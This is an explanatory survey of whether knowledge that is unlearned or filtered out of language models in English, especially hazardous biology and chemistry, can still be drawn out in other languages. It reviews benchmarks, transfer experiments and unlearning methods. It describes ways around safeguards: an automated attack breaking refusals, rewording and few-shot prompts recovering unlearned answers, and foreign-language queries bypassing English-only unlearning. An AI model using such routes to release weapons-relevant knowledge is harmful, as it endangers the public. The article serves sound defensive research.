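# Cross-lingual leakage of hazardous knowledge after unlearning or data filtering

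## How dangerous knowledge gets into a model, and two ways to take it out

Cross-lingual leakage happens when a developer removes knowledge from a language model in one language but users can still get it out in another. It matters most for dual-use science, meaning biology and chemistry that serve medicine and industry but could also help someone make a weapon. Developers try to keep the dangerous part out of their models in two ways. Data filtering deletes the documents that teach it before training starts. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Developers have built and tested both methods mostly in English, though many of their models learned from text in several languages and can answer in them.

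In 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Ignorance*).

### What a model picks up from its training text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Before training, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings, often a word or part of one, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens for the bilingual models in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. A name in Latin letters and the same name in Arabic script become different tokens, and their numbers don't show that they are the same name.

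Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make that token more likely. It repeats this for billions of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train models with 6.9 billion parameters, even though these were research models that they did not try to make competitive.

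A model can learn a harmless fact, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, from training text that states it many times. Giving "Princeton" a high probability after "Einstein died in" reduces the model's errors, so training adjusts its parameters to do that. Nobody enters the fact by hand, and it ends up spread over many parameters, so nobody can look it up and delete it.

Virology gets in by the same route, through the text of virology papers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew their collection of hazardous biology from papers in PubMed, the public index of biomedical literature. Some of the knowledge they count as risky is also useful. Gene therapy, for example, uses viral vectors to carry genes into cells. This overlap makes the dangerous knowledge hard to remove without losing useful knowledge too. O'Brien and colleagues built a word list from the PubMed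 collection and found at least two of its terms in 8.42 percent of their pretraining documents. The share was 9.36 percent in the last portion of their training text, which contained more science, but a classifier then checked those documents more closely and cleared nearly half of them.

### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

A filter is a word list or a classifier that picks out documents for deletion. Its recall is the share of the documents it should delete that it catches, and the model can learn from any it misses. Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't remove knowledge from a model that already exists. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their pretraining text for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Li and colleagues also object that users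 can put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen text. Restoring it took far more fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models than in unlearned ones.

Unlearning starts from the finished model. The developer gathers a forget set, the material the model should lose, and usually a retain set, material used to check or protect what it should keep. Further training then disrupts the model's internal processing of the forget set while keeping its processing of the retain set steady. The result can be erasure, where the stored fact is gone, or suppression, where the model still stores the fact but something blocks it from expressing it. The two can look alike from the model's outputs.

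Refusal training, the most common safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place. Li and colleagues showed this with Yi-34B, using two slightly reworded questions from their benchmark, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, that the model refused to answer. An automated attack, which searches for a string of text that breaks the refusal, extracted the correct answers in fewer than 50 steps. After unlearning, 2,500 steps of the same attack produced only gibberish. The sample is small, and the questions are proxies for hazardous knowledge rather than the most sensitive kind, but the contrast is what one would expect if refusal training leaves the knowledge intact.

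Who holds the parameters also matters. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, where the developer can screen requests and watch for misuse. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then change and run it without the developer's monitoring.

### Why a model might still answer in Spanish

Suppose a developer uses English text to make a model unlearn where Einstein died. The model then fails the question in English but answers "Princeton" when asked in Spanish. This could happen in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

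The model may refuse only in English. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested a classifier that blocks questions about a list of invented authors. It blocked every question in the original English, but only 80 percent of the same questions in French, 32.5 percent in Portuguese and 20 percent in Russian. Their own system, which matches questions by meaning with a multilingual model, blocked at least 95 percent in each of the three languages. The test used harmless, invented facts, but a screen on weapons questions could fail in the same way, and the fix would be to make it cover more languages.

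Alternatively, the unlearning may have only suppressed the fact, blocking access to it in English but leaving it in the parameters, so the Spanish question still retrieves it. In that case, the developer needs a deeper unlearning method, or one that works on several languages at once.

A model may have learned a hazardous fact twice, once from English text and once from Spanish. An experiment by Gaber and colleagues makes this plausible. They planted invented facts in the pretraining text of bilingual models and found that reading a fact in the other language helped a model answer a question only 0.9 to 5.9 percent as much as reading it in the question's language. If so little transfers, a model that can state a fact in both languages probably learned it from text in both. Unlearning the English copy would then leave the Spanish one, so the forget set would have to include Spanish text.

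Scoring is the quickest way to check for refusal. Instead of asking for an answer, an evaluator computes how probable the model makes the whole sentence "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" and compares it with the same sentence ending in Berlin or some other city, so the model has no chance to decline. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) score harmless encyclopaedic facts this way, comparing each right answer with four wrong ones. For an Iranian figure, the wrong answers are other large Iranian cities, so that a Persian name alone does not give the answer away. When the wrong answers were chosen at random, their models appeared to know a good deal more than they did.

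If the model no longer favors "Princeton" when asked in English where Einstein died, the evaluator next tries relearning. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on other facts that the developer unlearned at the same time, such as where Marie Curie and Isaac Newton died, and then asks about Einstein again. Those facts contain no hint of Princeton, so if the model favors that answer again, its parameters held the information all along. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this kind of test on information that models had learned in pretraining and recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

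Researchers need to control the training data to find out whether Spanish text supplied the answer. Oji and colleagues took a model pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on Persian text, after removing every sentence that named the subject of a fact. A model that still gave the right answer in Persian must have carried it over from English or guessed. Removing only the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer was not enough, because some trace of the fact remained. The same test in Spanish would need a model whose Spanish training text never mentions Einstein. This is the most decisive of the tests but the least available, because outsiders can't rerun a commercial model's pretraining.

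| If the truth is that the model | Scoring in English | English after relearning on other facts | Spanish, with Einstein cut from the Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuses only in English | Princeton wins | nothing to recover | Princeton |
| stores the fact, with its English expression blocked | Princeton loses | Princeton returns | Princeton |
| lost the English copy and has a separate Spanish one | Princeton loses | Princeton stays lost | Princeton disappears |

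A real model may fit more than one row. It can refuse in English and also have a separate Spanish copy of the knowledge. That copy might help the English answer return during relearning, which would make an erased English fact look merely blocked. Filtered models are somewhat easier to interpret because filtering doesn't block anything inside the model. If a filtered model answers in Spanish and doesn't refuse in English, the most likely reason is that Spanish documents got past the filter.

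### WMDP, the proxy for hazardous knowledge

A test made of real weapons instructions can't be published, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests harmless or less harmful facts close to the dangerous ones. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. MATS, a research mentoring programme that lists the paper, puts the total at 3,668 multiple-choice questions. Pan and Wang break this down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Another version of the paper has 4,157 questions, and that figure still circulates. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 percent.

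A successful unlearning run lowers the score towards that level without harming general ability. Li and colleagues reduced the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, while its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. However, the model lost most of the introductory virology knowledge that MMLU tests. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gain would justify the damage to general ability.

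The biology part has some support as a proxy. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The withheld questions were written by the same process in the same format, so the similar scores show less about what a person could do with the knowledge. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows.

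O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions. They made two cleaner subsets. One has 868 questions and leaves out every item that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores each answer separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. The flaw also affects cross-lingual tests, because a long answer in English usually stays long in translation. An unlearned model that scores 46 percent on a Spanish WMDP might have leaked knowledge, or it might be picking the longest option.

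Low scores can also mislead, because a model may still have the knowledge. Pan and Wang put a refusal system in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and its biology score fell from 69.7 to 25.6 percent without any change to its parameters. They call the method unlearning, but they state that the knowledge remains in the model, and by the definitions above the method is refusal. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods that do change the parameters and found that simply rewording the questions, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only from below 10 percent, which on a four-option test is worse than the 25 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so such a score doesn't show that it lacked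 the knowledge.

In *SHRED* (2026), Hu, Rostami and colleagues raised a different doubt, about whether the forget corpus supplied with WMDP teaches what the questions test. They searched the corpus for distinctive words from each correct answer and found a match for only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of those matches and judged one to be real. In another, the word "special" in an answer about passwords had matched "specially" in a text about graphics memory. From this they estimate that the corpus teaches 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are a small sample for that estimate, but even if every match were real, the corpus would teach only 46.1 percent of these questions. They found matches for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but did not inspect any of them, so the finding doesn't carry over to the part of WMDP that matters most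 for weapons. Where the corpus doesn't teach what the questions test, a method that removes exactly what the corpus contains will look weaker than one that damages the model's knowledge of the whole subject.

### TOFU, the invented authors

Nobody knows exactly which documents taught a model a given real fact. *TOFU* (2024), the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 200 fictional authors from set attributes such as birthplace and gender, with 20 questions and answers for each, 4,000 in all. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors while keeping the rest. They can also train a second model without the forgotten authors to show what perfect forgetting would look like. For real hazardous knowledge, that comparison would require a new pretraining run. The design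 also suits multilingual work because researchers can translate the biographies and choose which languages to train on.

The drawback of invented facts is that they are less realistic. An invented author's birthday lacks the connections to related knowledge that a fact in virology has, and the model learns it in a brief fine-tuning run rather than from documents scattered throughout pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is on facts from pretraining. The fine-tuning may also distort the model under test. Hu and colleagues found that TOFU models gave wrong answers to ordinary questions, such as which city the Chernobyl disaster happened in, and they argue that the invented biographies had displaced knowledge the model already had.

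## Whether a fact learned in one language is available in another

If a model stores separate English and Spanish copies of a fact, unlearning it in English would leave the Spanish copy intact, so it matters how often models store facts this way. Researchers study this through cross-lingual transfer, the degree to which learning or losing a fact in one language changes what the model knows in another. They have mostly measured the effects of learning, using harmless facts such as people's birthplaces and details about invented companies.

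### Speaking a language and knowing its facts

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, distinguish between transferring a skill and transferring knowledge. A model transfers a skill if it learns to summarise from English examples and can then summarise Hindi documents. It transfers knowledge if it can state in Hindi a fact that it read only in English. Their example is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. German websites mention this often and other websites hardly ever, so a model could write excellent Hindi and still fail to name Meister when asked in Hindi who dubs Pitt into German.

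One study tested whether facts learned in one language are available in another, using 384 questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. Each question was translated into the other 11. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only about 34.5 percent of the cases correctly in both the original language and the other one. When the prompt also included the article in its original language, the figure rose to 94.3 percent. The model could read German and answer in Hindi, but it often couldn't recall in Hindi something it had learned in German.

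In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of Wikipedia documents in which only the non-English one contained the answer, using facts too recent for the models to have learned in training. Five models that the researchers class as closed, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did about equally well whichever language the question was in. Three smaller open-weight models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. This is a test of reading, so a good score doesn't show where a model keeps what it has memorised.

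### What one reading in another language is worth

Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and planted them in the pretraining text so they could control how often each one appeared in each language. Unlike TOFU's biographies, these facts were scattered among billions of tokens of ordinary web text.

The researchers prepared 200 to 300 short passages about each fact in each language, in forms such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They split the facts into 16 groups of 128 and gave each group a different pair of target counts, one per language, chosen from 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 readings. Each fact in one group, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. They spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so the English and Arabic forms had no tokens in common. After training,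 the model answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. None of these questions had appeared in its training text.

They then fitted a straight line to the results. For questions in English, the line is:

accuracy = a + b₁ × (readings in English) + b₂ × (readings in Arabic)

Here a is the accuracy the line predicts for a fact the model never read, b₁ is the gain in accuracy from each English reading, and b₂ is the gain from each Arabic reading. For questions in English, the score, CL_eq, is 100 × b₂ ÷ b₁. The calculation is repeated for questions in Arabic, and the two results are averaged. A score of 100 percent means reading a fact in the other language helps as much as reading it in the question's own language, and 0 means it doesn't help.

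Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly answers 40 percent of English questions about facts it has never read. Each English reading of a fact adds 0.2 percentage points, and each Arabic reading adds 0.01. The score from Arabic to English is then 100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percent, so twenty Arabic readings raise accuracy as much as one English reading. Accuracy on English questions would reach 80 percent for a fact read 200 times in English, but 42 percent for a fact read 200 times only in Arabic. Because the score divides by the gain from reading in the question's own language, a model does not score higher just because it is better at learning facts.

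In the real experiment, transfer was close to zero. For the 360-million-parameter model, the fitted line implies that 1,000 English readings raised accuracy on English questions by about 49 points, while 1,000 Arabic readings raised it by about 0.3. Averaged over both directions, CL_eq was 0.9 percent for English and Arabic and 1.9 percent for English and Russian. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 5.9 percent for English and Arabic. The 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, so training on Arabic had improved its general English while transferring almost none of the facts.

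These percentages are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.9 figure runs from −5.5 to 7.4, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. A straight line fits the data poorly because accuracy climbs steeply over the first few hundred readings and flattens out near 1,000. A logarithmic curve fits better and gives a much lower score, 0.15 percent. The researchers prefer the straight line because the curve's three parameters can compensate for one another, which makes the transfer figure hard to estimate. Both methods mostly rank the experiments in the same order, and both put ordinary English–Arabic training near zero. A second set of invented facts, about people with common names, gave 1.3 percent.

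### Why separate tokens make separate stores

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these could block transfer. To isolate one difference, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English with identical grammar, word order and meaning but different token numbers. They doubled the vocabulary and added 65,536 to every token number in the second copy, so if "spice" was token 5,000 in the first copy, it was token 70,536 in the second. The score was −2.6 percent, which given the noise means no transfer, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored −1.5 percent. When the small model was given the same documents in both copies, apart from the planted facts, the score was −0.1 percent.

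The likely reason is that pretraining doesn't require the model to connect the two copies of English. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts (960 numbers in the smaller model). No passage contains tokens from both copies, so the model can predict the next token well in each copy without connecting token 5,000 with token 70,536. When it learns that Arqous comes from celery, it associates the fact with the tokens in that training passage.

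The embeddings fit this explanation. The model had arranged words in much the same pattern in each copy of English, and a single mathematical transformation could roughly convert one arrangement into the other. But the model had learned the two copies separately and had not aligned them, so the two tokens for the same word were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.012 on a scale where 1 means identical.

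The researchers then tied varying amounts of the embeddings of each word's two tokens, so that both tokens used the same numbers in the tied part. CL_eq was 8.6 percent with 20 percent of the embedding tied and 82.7 percent with 50 percent tied. Fully sharing only the most frequent 2 percent of tokens also worked well, with a score of 59.9 percent. Starting each pair with identical embeddings and letting training change them freely was less reliable than a permanent tie. The score was 78.6 percent because training had made some of the pairs differ again.

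For real languages, the researchers tried word-by-word translation, replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent while keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". Software can reverse the mapping, so a user would still read and write ordinary Arabic. The table gives CL_eq for this method and for two controls that put English tokens in the text without matching their meanings.

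| Form of the non-English text | Arabic, 360M parameters | Arabic, 7B parameters | Russian, 360M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own script | 0.9% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| English words from a correct dictionary | 12.6% | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| English words from a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% | not reported | 3.6% |
| Arabic words spelled in Latin letters | −0.3% | not reported | not applicable |

Sharing an alphabet was therefore not enough, and transfer improved clearly only when the shared tokens also had the same meaning. Even then, it fell far short of transfer between two tied copies of English, which suggests that flaws in the dictionary or differences in grammar also limit it. For English questions, reading a fact in the converted Arabic was worth 17.9 percent as much as reading it in English, compared with 7.3 percent in the reverse direction.

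None of these experiments paired English with a language such as Spanish or French, which uses the same alphabet and has many similar words. The results with shared tokens suggest that transfer between such pairs would be higher, but it is hard to say by how much. An overlap covering 8 percent of the vocabulary gave a CL_eq of only 1.6 percent between English and Arabic, against 51.7 percent between two copies of English.

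### Evidence that languages share what they learn

Studies of the internals of language models seem to suggest the opposite. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes an account, proposed by several groups, in which a model converts input from any language into a shared space of concepts, works there, and converts the result into the output language. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of words in several languages. Neurons in its early and middle layers responded to the concept regardless of language, and neurons that tracked the language were most common in the final layers.

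*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in grammar, with models using common internal features for grammatical concepts across very different languages, even when their training text was mostly English. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traced how five families of models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, and found that the models reuse some, but not all, of the same machinery across languages. The overlap was greatest between languages that mark agreement in comparable ways.

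Both lines of evidence can be right, because common concepts and grammatical patterns may well converge across languages while rare facts remain tied to the language in which the model first learned them. The word "small" and its translations appear a vast number of times in the training data for every language the model learns, in similar contexts, whereas Arqous appeared at most 1,000 times.

Studies that ask models for real facts give more mixed results than studies of planted facts or grammar. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) had models rank about ten possible answers to the same question in two languages, then measured how closely the rankings agreed, giving most weight to the top answers. BLOOM-3b, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 25 percent across 17 languages, where 100 percent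 means identical rankings. Agreement was higher among English, French, Spanish and other languages in the Latin alphabet, including Vietnamese and Turkish, which are not related to English. The measure also counts agreement on wrong answers, so it shows how similar the model's answers are in two languages rather than how much the model knows.

A model that answers a question the same way in every language may still store more than one copy of the fact. For example, it may have learned that Alan Turing was born in London separately from English and French text. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* by altering selected model parameters to replace a correct answer with a false one in a single language, then asking the question in 12 others. If a false answer introduced in English also appeared in French, the two languages probably drew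 on the same copy.

BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model, shared facts between languages with different scripts better than the other models tested. A fact it had learned in one language was also available in a language with another script 36 percent of the time on average, but an edit made in one language carried over only 8.4 percent of the time. Edits spread much more readily among languages that use the Latin alphabet, and among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which use Cyrillic. In a separate small study, Qi and colleagues found that facts inserted in English spread only to languages in which the model's answers already closely matched its English ones.

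Editing experiments are the closest of these to unlearning, because they change what a model says in one language and then test it in others. But an edit might change how the model retrieves a fact from an English question without changing the stored fact, so these experiments could miss some facts that are shared across languages. Three editing methods gave strongly correlated results, which makes an accident of one method less likely, but all three could have the same weakness.

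### How low transfer and decent recall fit together

Large commercial models carry many facts across languages. Goldman and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in its original language, it also answered correctly in another language 65.0 percent of the time. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did so between 17 and 40 percent of the time. The rate varied widely by language pair. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, it was 100 percent from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5 percent from Portuguese to Japanese.

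A score of 65 percent and a CL_eq of 0.9 can both be correct because they measure different quantities. CL_eq measures how much a single reading in one language is worth in another, while Goldman and colleagues measured the share of known facts that survived a change of language. A fact that appears often enough can survive even if each reading is worth very little in the other language. At the lower estimate of 0.15 percent, 100,000 English readings would be worth 150 Arabic ones, which falls in the range where accuracy was rising fast. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the 1,000 readings that Gaber and colleagues tested, so it shows only that the two results are compatible.

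Goldman and colleagues' figure may also overestimate transfer. They assumed that a topic with no article in the Hindi Wikipedia was rare in Hindi text generally, but they couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data. Some answers that appeared to transfer from German may have come from Hindi pages.

That doubt doesn't apply to the study by Oji and colleagues, who deleted every mention of a fact's subject from their Persian text and still found some transfer. Of the facts their 572-million-parameter model got right in English, it got 39.9 percent right in Persian. Of the facts it got wrong in English, it got 24.4 percent right in Persian, about the same as a model that had never trained on Persian. Deleting a similar amount of random text, but keeping every sentence about the facts, made no difference to Persian accuracy, so the loss of text alone did not explain the low scores.

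Transfer depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in English. Scores were close to the level of guessing for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, and 46 to 51 percent for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. On the most common of these, a model trained on the complete Persian text scored 82 percent, so even abundant English did not replace reading about the subject in Persian. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training and similarly found that recall depended mainly on how frequent a fact was, in any language, though the model could also state some rare non-English facts that it had probably learned from English.

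A model may therefore hold some facts in common across languages and others separately. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) examined the older model mBERT in 53 languages and sorted its facts into independent, shared and transferred ones. Specialist scientific facts are probably more often independent, since the details of a laboratory method appear far less often than Einstein's place of death. However, many languages keep species names and chemical formulas in Latin letters, so an organism's name may consist of the same tokens in a Russian paper as in an English one, which could make such facts less likely to be independent. Gaber and colleagues' work doesn't settle the matter for biology, because they deliberately excluded such overlap from their invented names. The ECLeKTic test doesn't settle it either, because its human checkers removed questions on science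 and other general knowledge.

### What larger models might change

Increasing a model's size improves its recall of facts more reliably than it improves the sharing of those facts between languages. Qi and colleagues found that a fivefold increase in BLOOM's size raised agreement between languages by only about 2 points. Goldman and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The larger models knew more facts, but the proportion that transferred to other languages levelled off at around 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size added about 7 points.

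Gaber and colleagues' own comparison is less clear. The English–Arabic score rose from 0.9 to 5.9 percent between the small and large models by the straight-line method, but fell from 0.15 to 0.09 percent by the logarithmic one. The increase is also within the uncertainty of the smaller model's score. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so its behaviour is weak evidence about companies' leading systems, whose sizes are undisclosed but almost certainly far larger.

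Changes to training might improve cross-lingual consistency more than increasing model size does, though the evidence conflicts. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that mixing languages within the training text, or training the model to align matching words, gave the most promising gains in consistency. Gaber and colleagues tried similar methods during pretraining and got scores of no more than 2.5 percent for English and Arabic. They had kept the planted facts out of the mixed text, so they were testing whether mixing would help a model share other facts that it read in only one language. Mixing did work between their two copies of English, where it raised the score to 71.8 percent.

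*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) examined models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It found that a difference in script predicted failures better than a difference in language or language family. Supplying the important names in their original script helped most on questions that crossed scripts. The researchers also trained two models to consider how a name might be spelled elsewhere, which narrowed the gap between scripts. Because a model can learn to search for a fact under its foreign name, some of the apparent barrier seems to be a retrieval problem.

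That kind of training would improve access without merging the copies. After a developer makes a model unlearn a fact in English, the model could still switch to the Russian name during its reasoning, recall the answer from its Russian copy and translate it. The experiments with harmless facts make this plausible, but they did not involve unlearning.

### Predictions for unlearning and filtering

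If a model stores separate copies of a fact for different languages, unlearning in English alone will be incomplete wherever the model also learned the material in another language. More knowledge should remain in languages with a different script, such as Russian, Arabic or Chinese, than in Spanish or French, where edits spread more easily. The amount should also depend on the subject. Basic virology appears in textbooks in many languages, so a model has probably seen it in several of them. If a specialised technique appears almost entirely in English papers, there may be no Russian copy, and a Russian answer would rely on whatever transferred from English. Even if the languages share a single copy, unlearning may only suppress the fact in English. Researchers investigate this possibility by examining a model layer by layer.

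Low transfer between languages partly helps developers who filter training data. If an English-trained filter removes the English documents on a dangerous subject but misses the Russian ones, the model should learn the subject mostly in Russian. Little of that knowledge should appear in its English answers, and CL_eq can be used to estimate how much. But a user can ask in Russian and translate the reply, so this protects only against people who ask in English. The protection also weakens as models get better at retrieving knowledge across languages.

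Text that a filter misses may leak a dangerous fact without stating it outright. Oji and colleagues tried a lighter deletion that removed only sentences pairing the subject with the answer. Their model then answered correctly in Persian on 30.1 percent of the facts it didn't know in English, compared with 24.4 percent after the full deletion. They suspect that it pieced the connection together from neighbouring sentences. A filter that removes explicit instructions in Russian but leaves the surrounding discussion could leave a model with some of the same knowledge.

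## How much survives in other languages after unlearning in one

Since 2024, researchers have directly tested how much knowledge a model keeps in other languages after unlearning it in one. Much of what they removed in one language survived in others, though they worked with invented authors, invented people, false news stories and national stereotypes rather than hazardous science.

### How the common methods work

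One of TOFU's invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, comes from Kuwait City. A forget set that targets him contains a question about his birthplace, x, and the answer, y. P(y | x) stands for the probability that the model gives to that answer after that question. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log P(y | x), which is small when the model finds the right answer likely. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising:

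L_GA = average over the forget set of log P(y | x)

At each step, the training program computes the gradient of L_GA, which gives, for each parameter, how fast L_GA would rise if that parameter increased. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L_GA, so "Kuwait City" becomes less likely.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent keeps moving the parameters away from their starting values at a steady rate, even when the answer is already very unlikely. They also used it to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 1 percent of the authors in the TOFU benchmark. After six steps, the model came closest to one that had never seen those authors, then it quickly got worse. Models that go through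 too much gradient ascent often produce gibberish.

Developers usually add a retain term to limit the damage:

L = L_GA − average over the retain set of log P(y | x)

The added term is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, so each step now makes the forget-set answers less likely and the retain-set answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that this helped but didn't prevent the collapse.

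Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only rejected answers, which here are the answers in the forget set. It compares the current probability of each answer with P₀(y | x), the probability before unlearning began:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β)

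Here β is a constant that the developer chooses. The gradient of L_NPO is the same as for gradient ascent, except that it multiplies each example by a weight:

W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

With β = 1, P equals P₀ at the start, so W is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. W falls to 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and to 0.02 when it has a hundredth, so NPO nearly stops updating the model on answers it has already lost. With a retain term, NPO was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that made the model forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors without badly damaging it. All of this work was in English.

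### Where the forget set's language comes in

These formulas depend on language only through the text of x and y. If the forget set is in English, P(y | x) is always the probability of an English answer to an English question, and no term measures how the model answers in French. Unlearning can change the French answers only through parameters that both languages use.

A short calculation gives the size of that side effect. Let g_en be the gradient of the log-probability of the English answer, and g_fr the gradient for the same answer in French. One small step of gradient ascent, of size η, changes the log-probability of the French answer by approximately:

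−η × (g_en · g_fr)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If both answers depend on the same parameters in the same way, the sum is large, and unlearning in English makes the French answer less likely too. If the model stores separate copies, as Gaber and colleagues' planted facts suggest, the sum is close to zero and the French answer hardly changes. If the sum is negative, which is also possible, unlearning in English makes the French answer more likely.

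NPO multiplies this side effect by W, which depends only on the English answer. Once the English answer is unlikely, training also stops pushing down the French answer, even if the model still gives it a high probability. NPO should therefore leave more knowledge in other languages than gradient ascent does. A retain term adds no pressure to forget in French, because the retain set contains other facts. If the retain set includes French text, it tends to keep the model's behavior in French from changing.

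### Unlearning invented authors in one of ten languages

*Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how unlearning in one language affects the others, for every pairing of ten languages. The researchers translated TOFU with Google Translate, and native speakers who checked a sample in each language found the translations accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on all 200 of TOFU's fictitious authors in all ten languages. They made the model unlearn two of these authors in one language and tested it in all ten. The model was trained on every fact in every language, so it may have stored several copies of each.

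The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answer's tokens, P(y | x)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. The table shows the score for the two forgotten authors after unlearning in English only. The goal is to match a model that never trained on those authors. "Ascent" means gradient ascent with a retain term, and the KL version adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on material that unlearning should not affect.

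| Language of the question | Before unlearning | Never trained on the two authors | Ascent | Ascent with KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
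| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

After unlearning with any of the methods, the model still gave the answers a higher probability in the other nine languages than a model that had never seen them. NPO left the most knowledge in those languages, as expected from its weight W, but it also removed less in English. The order of the languages mostly fits the evidence on transfer. French and Indonesian, which share the Latin alphabet with English, were among the languages where the model forgot the most, and it forgot the least in Farsi and Hindi. Korean is an exception, because it has its own script but the model forgot about as much in it as in Indonesian. The Hindi result is harder to interpret than the others, since even a model that never saw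 the two authors scored 0.31 in Hindi.

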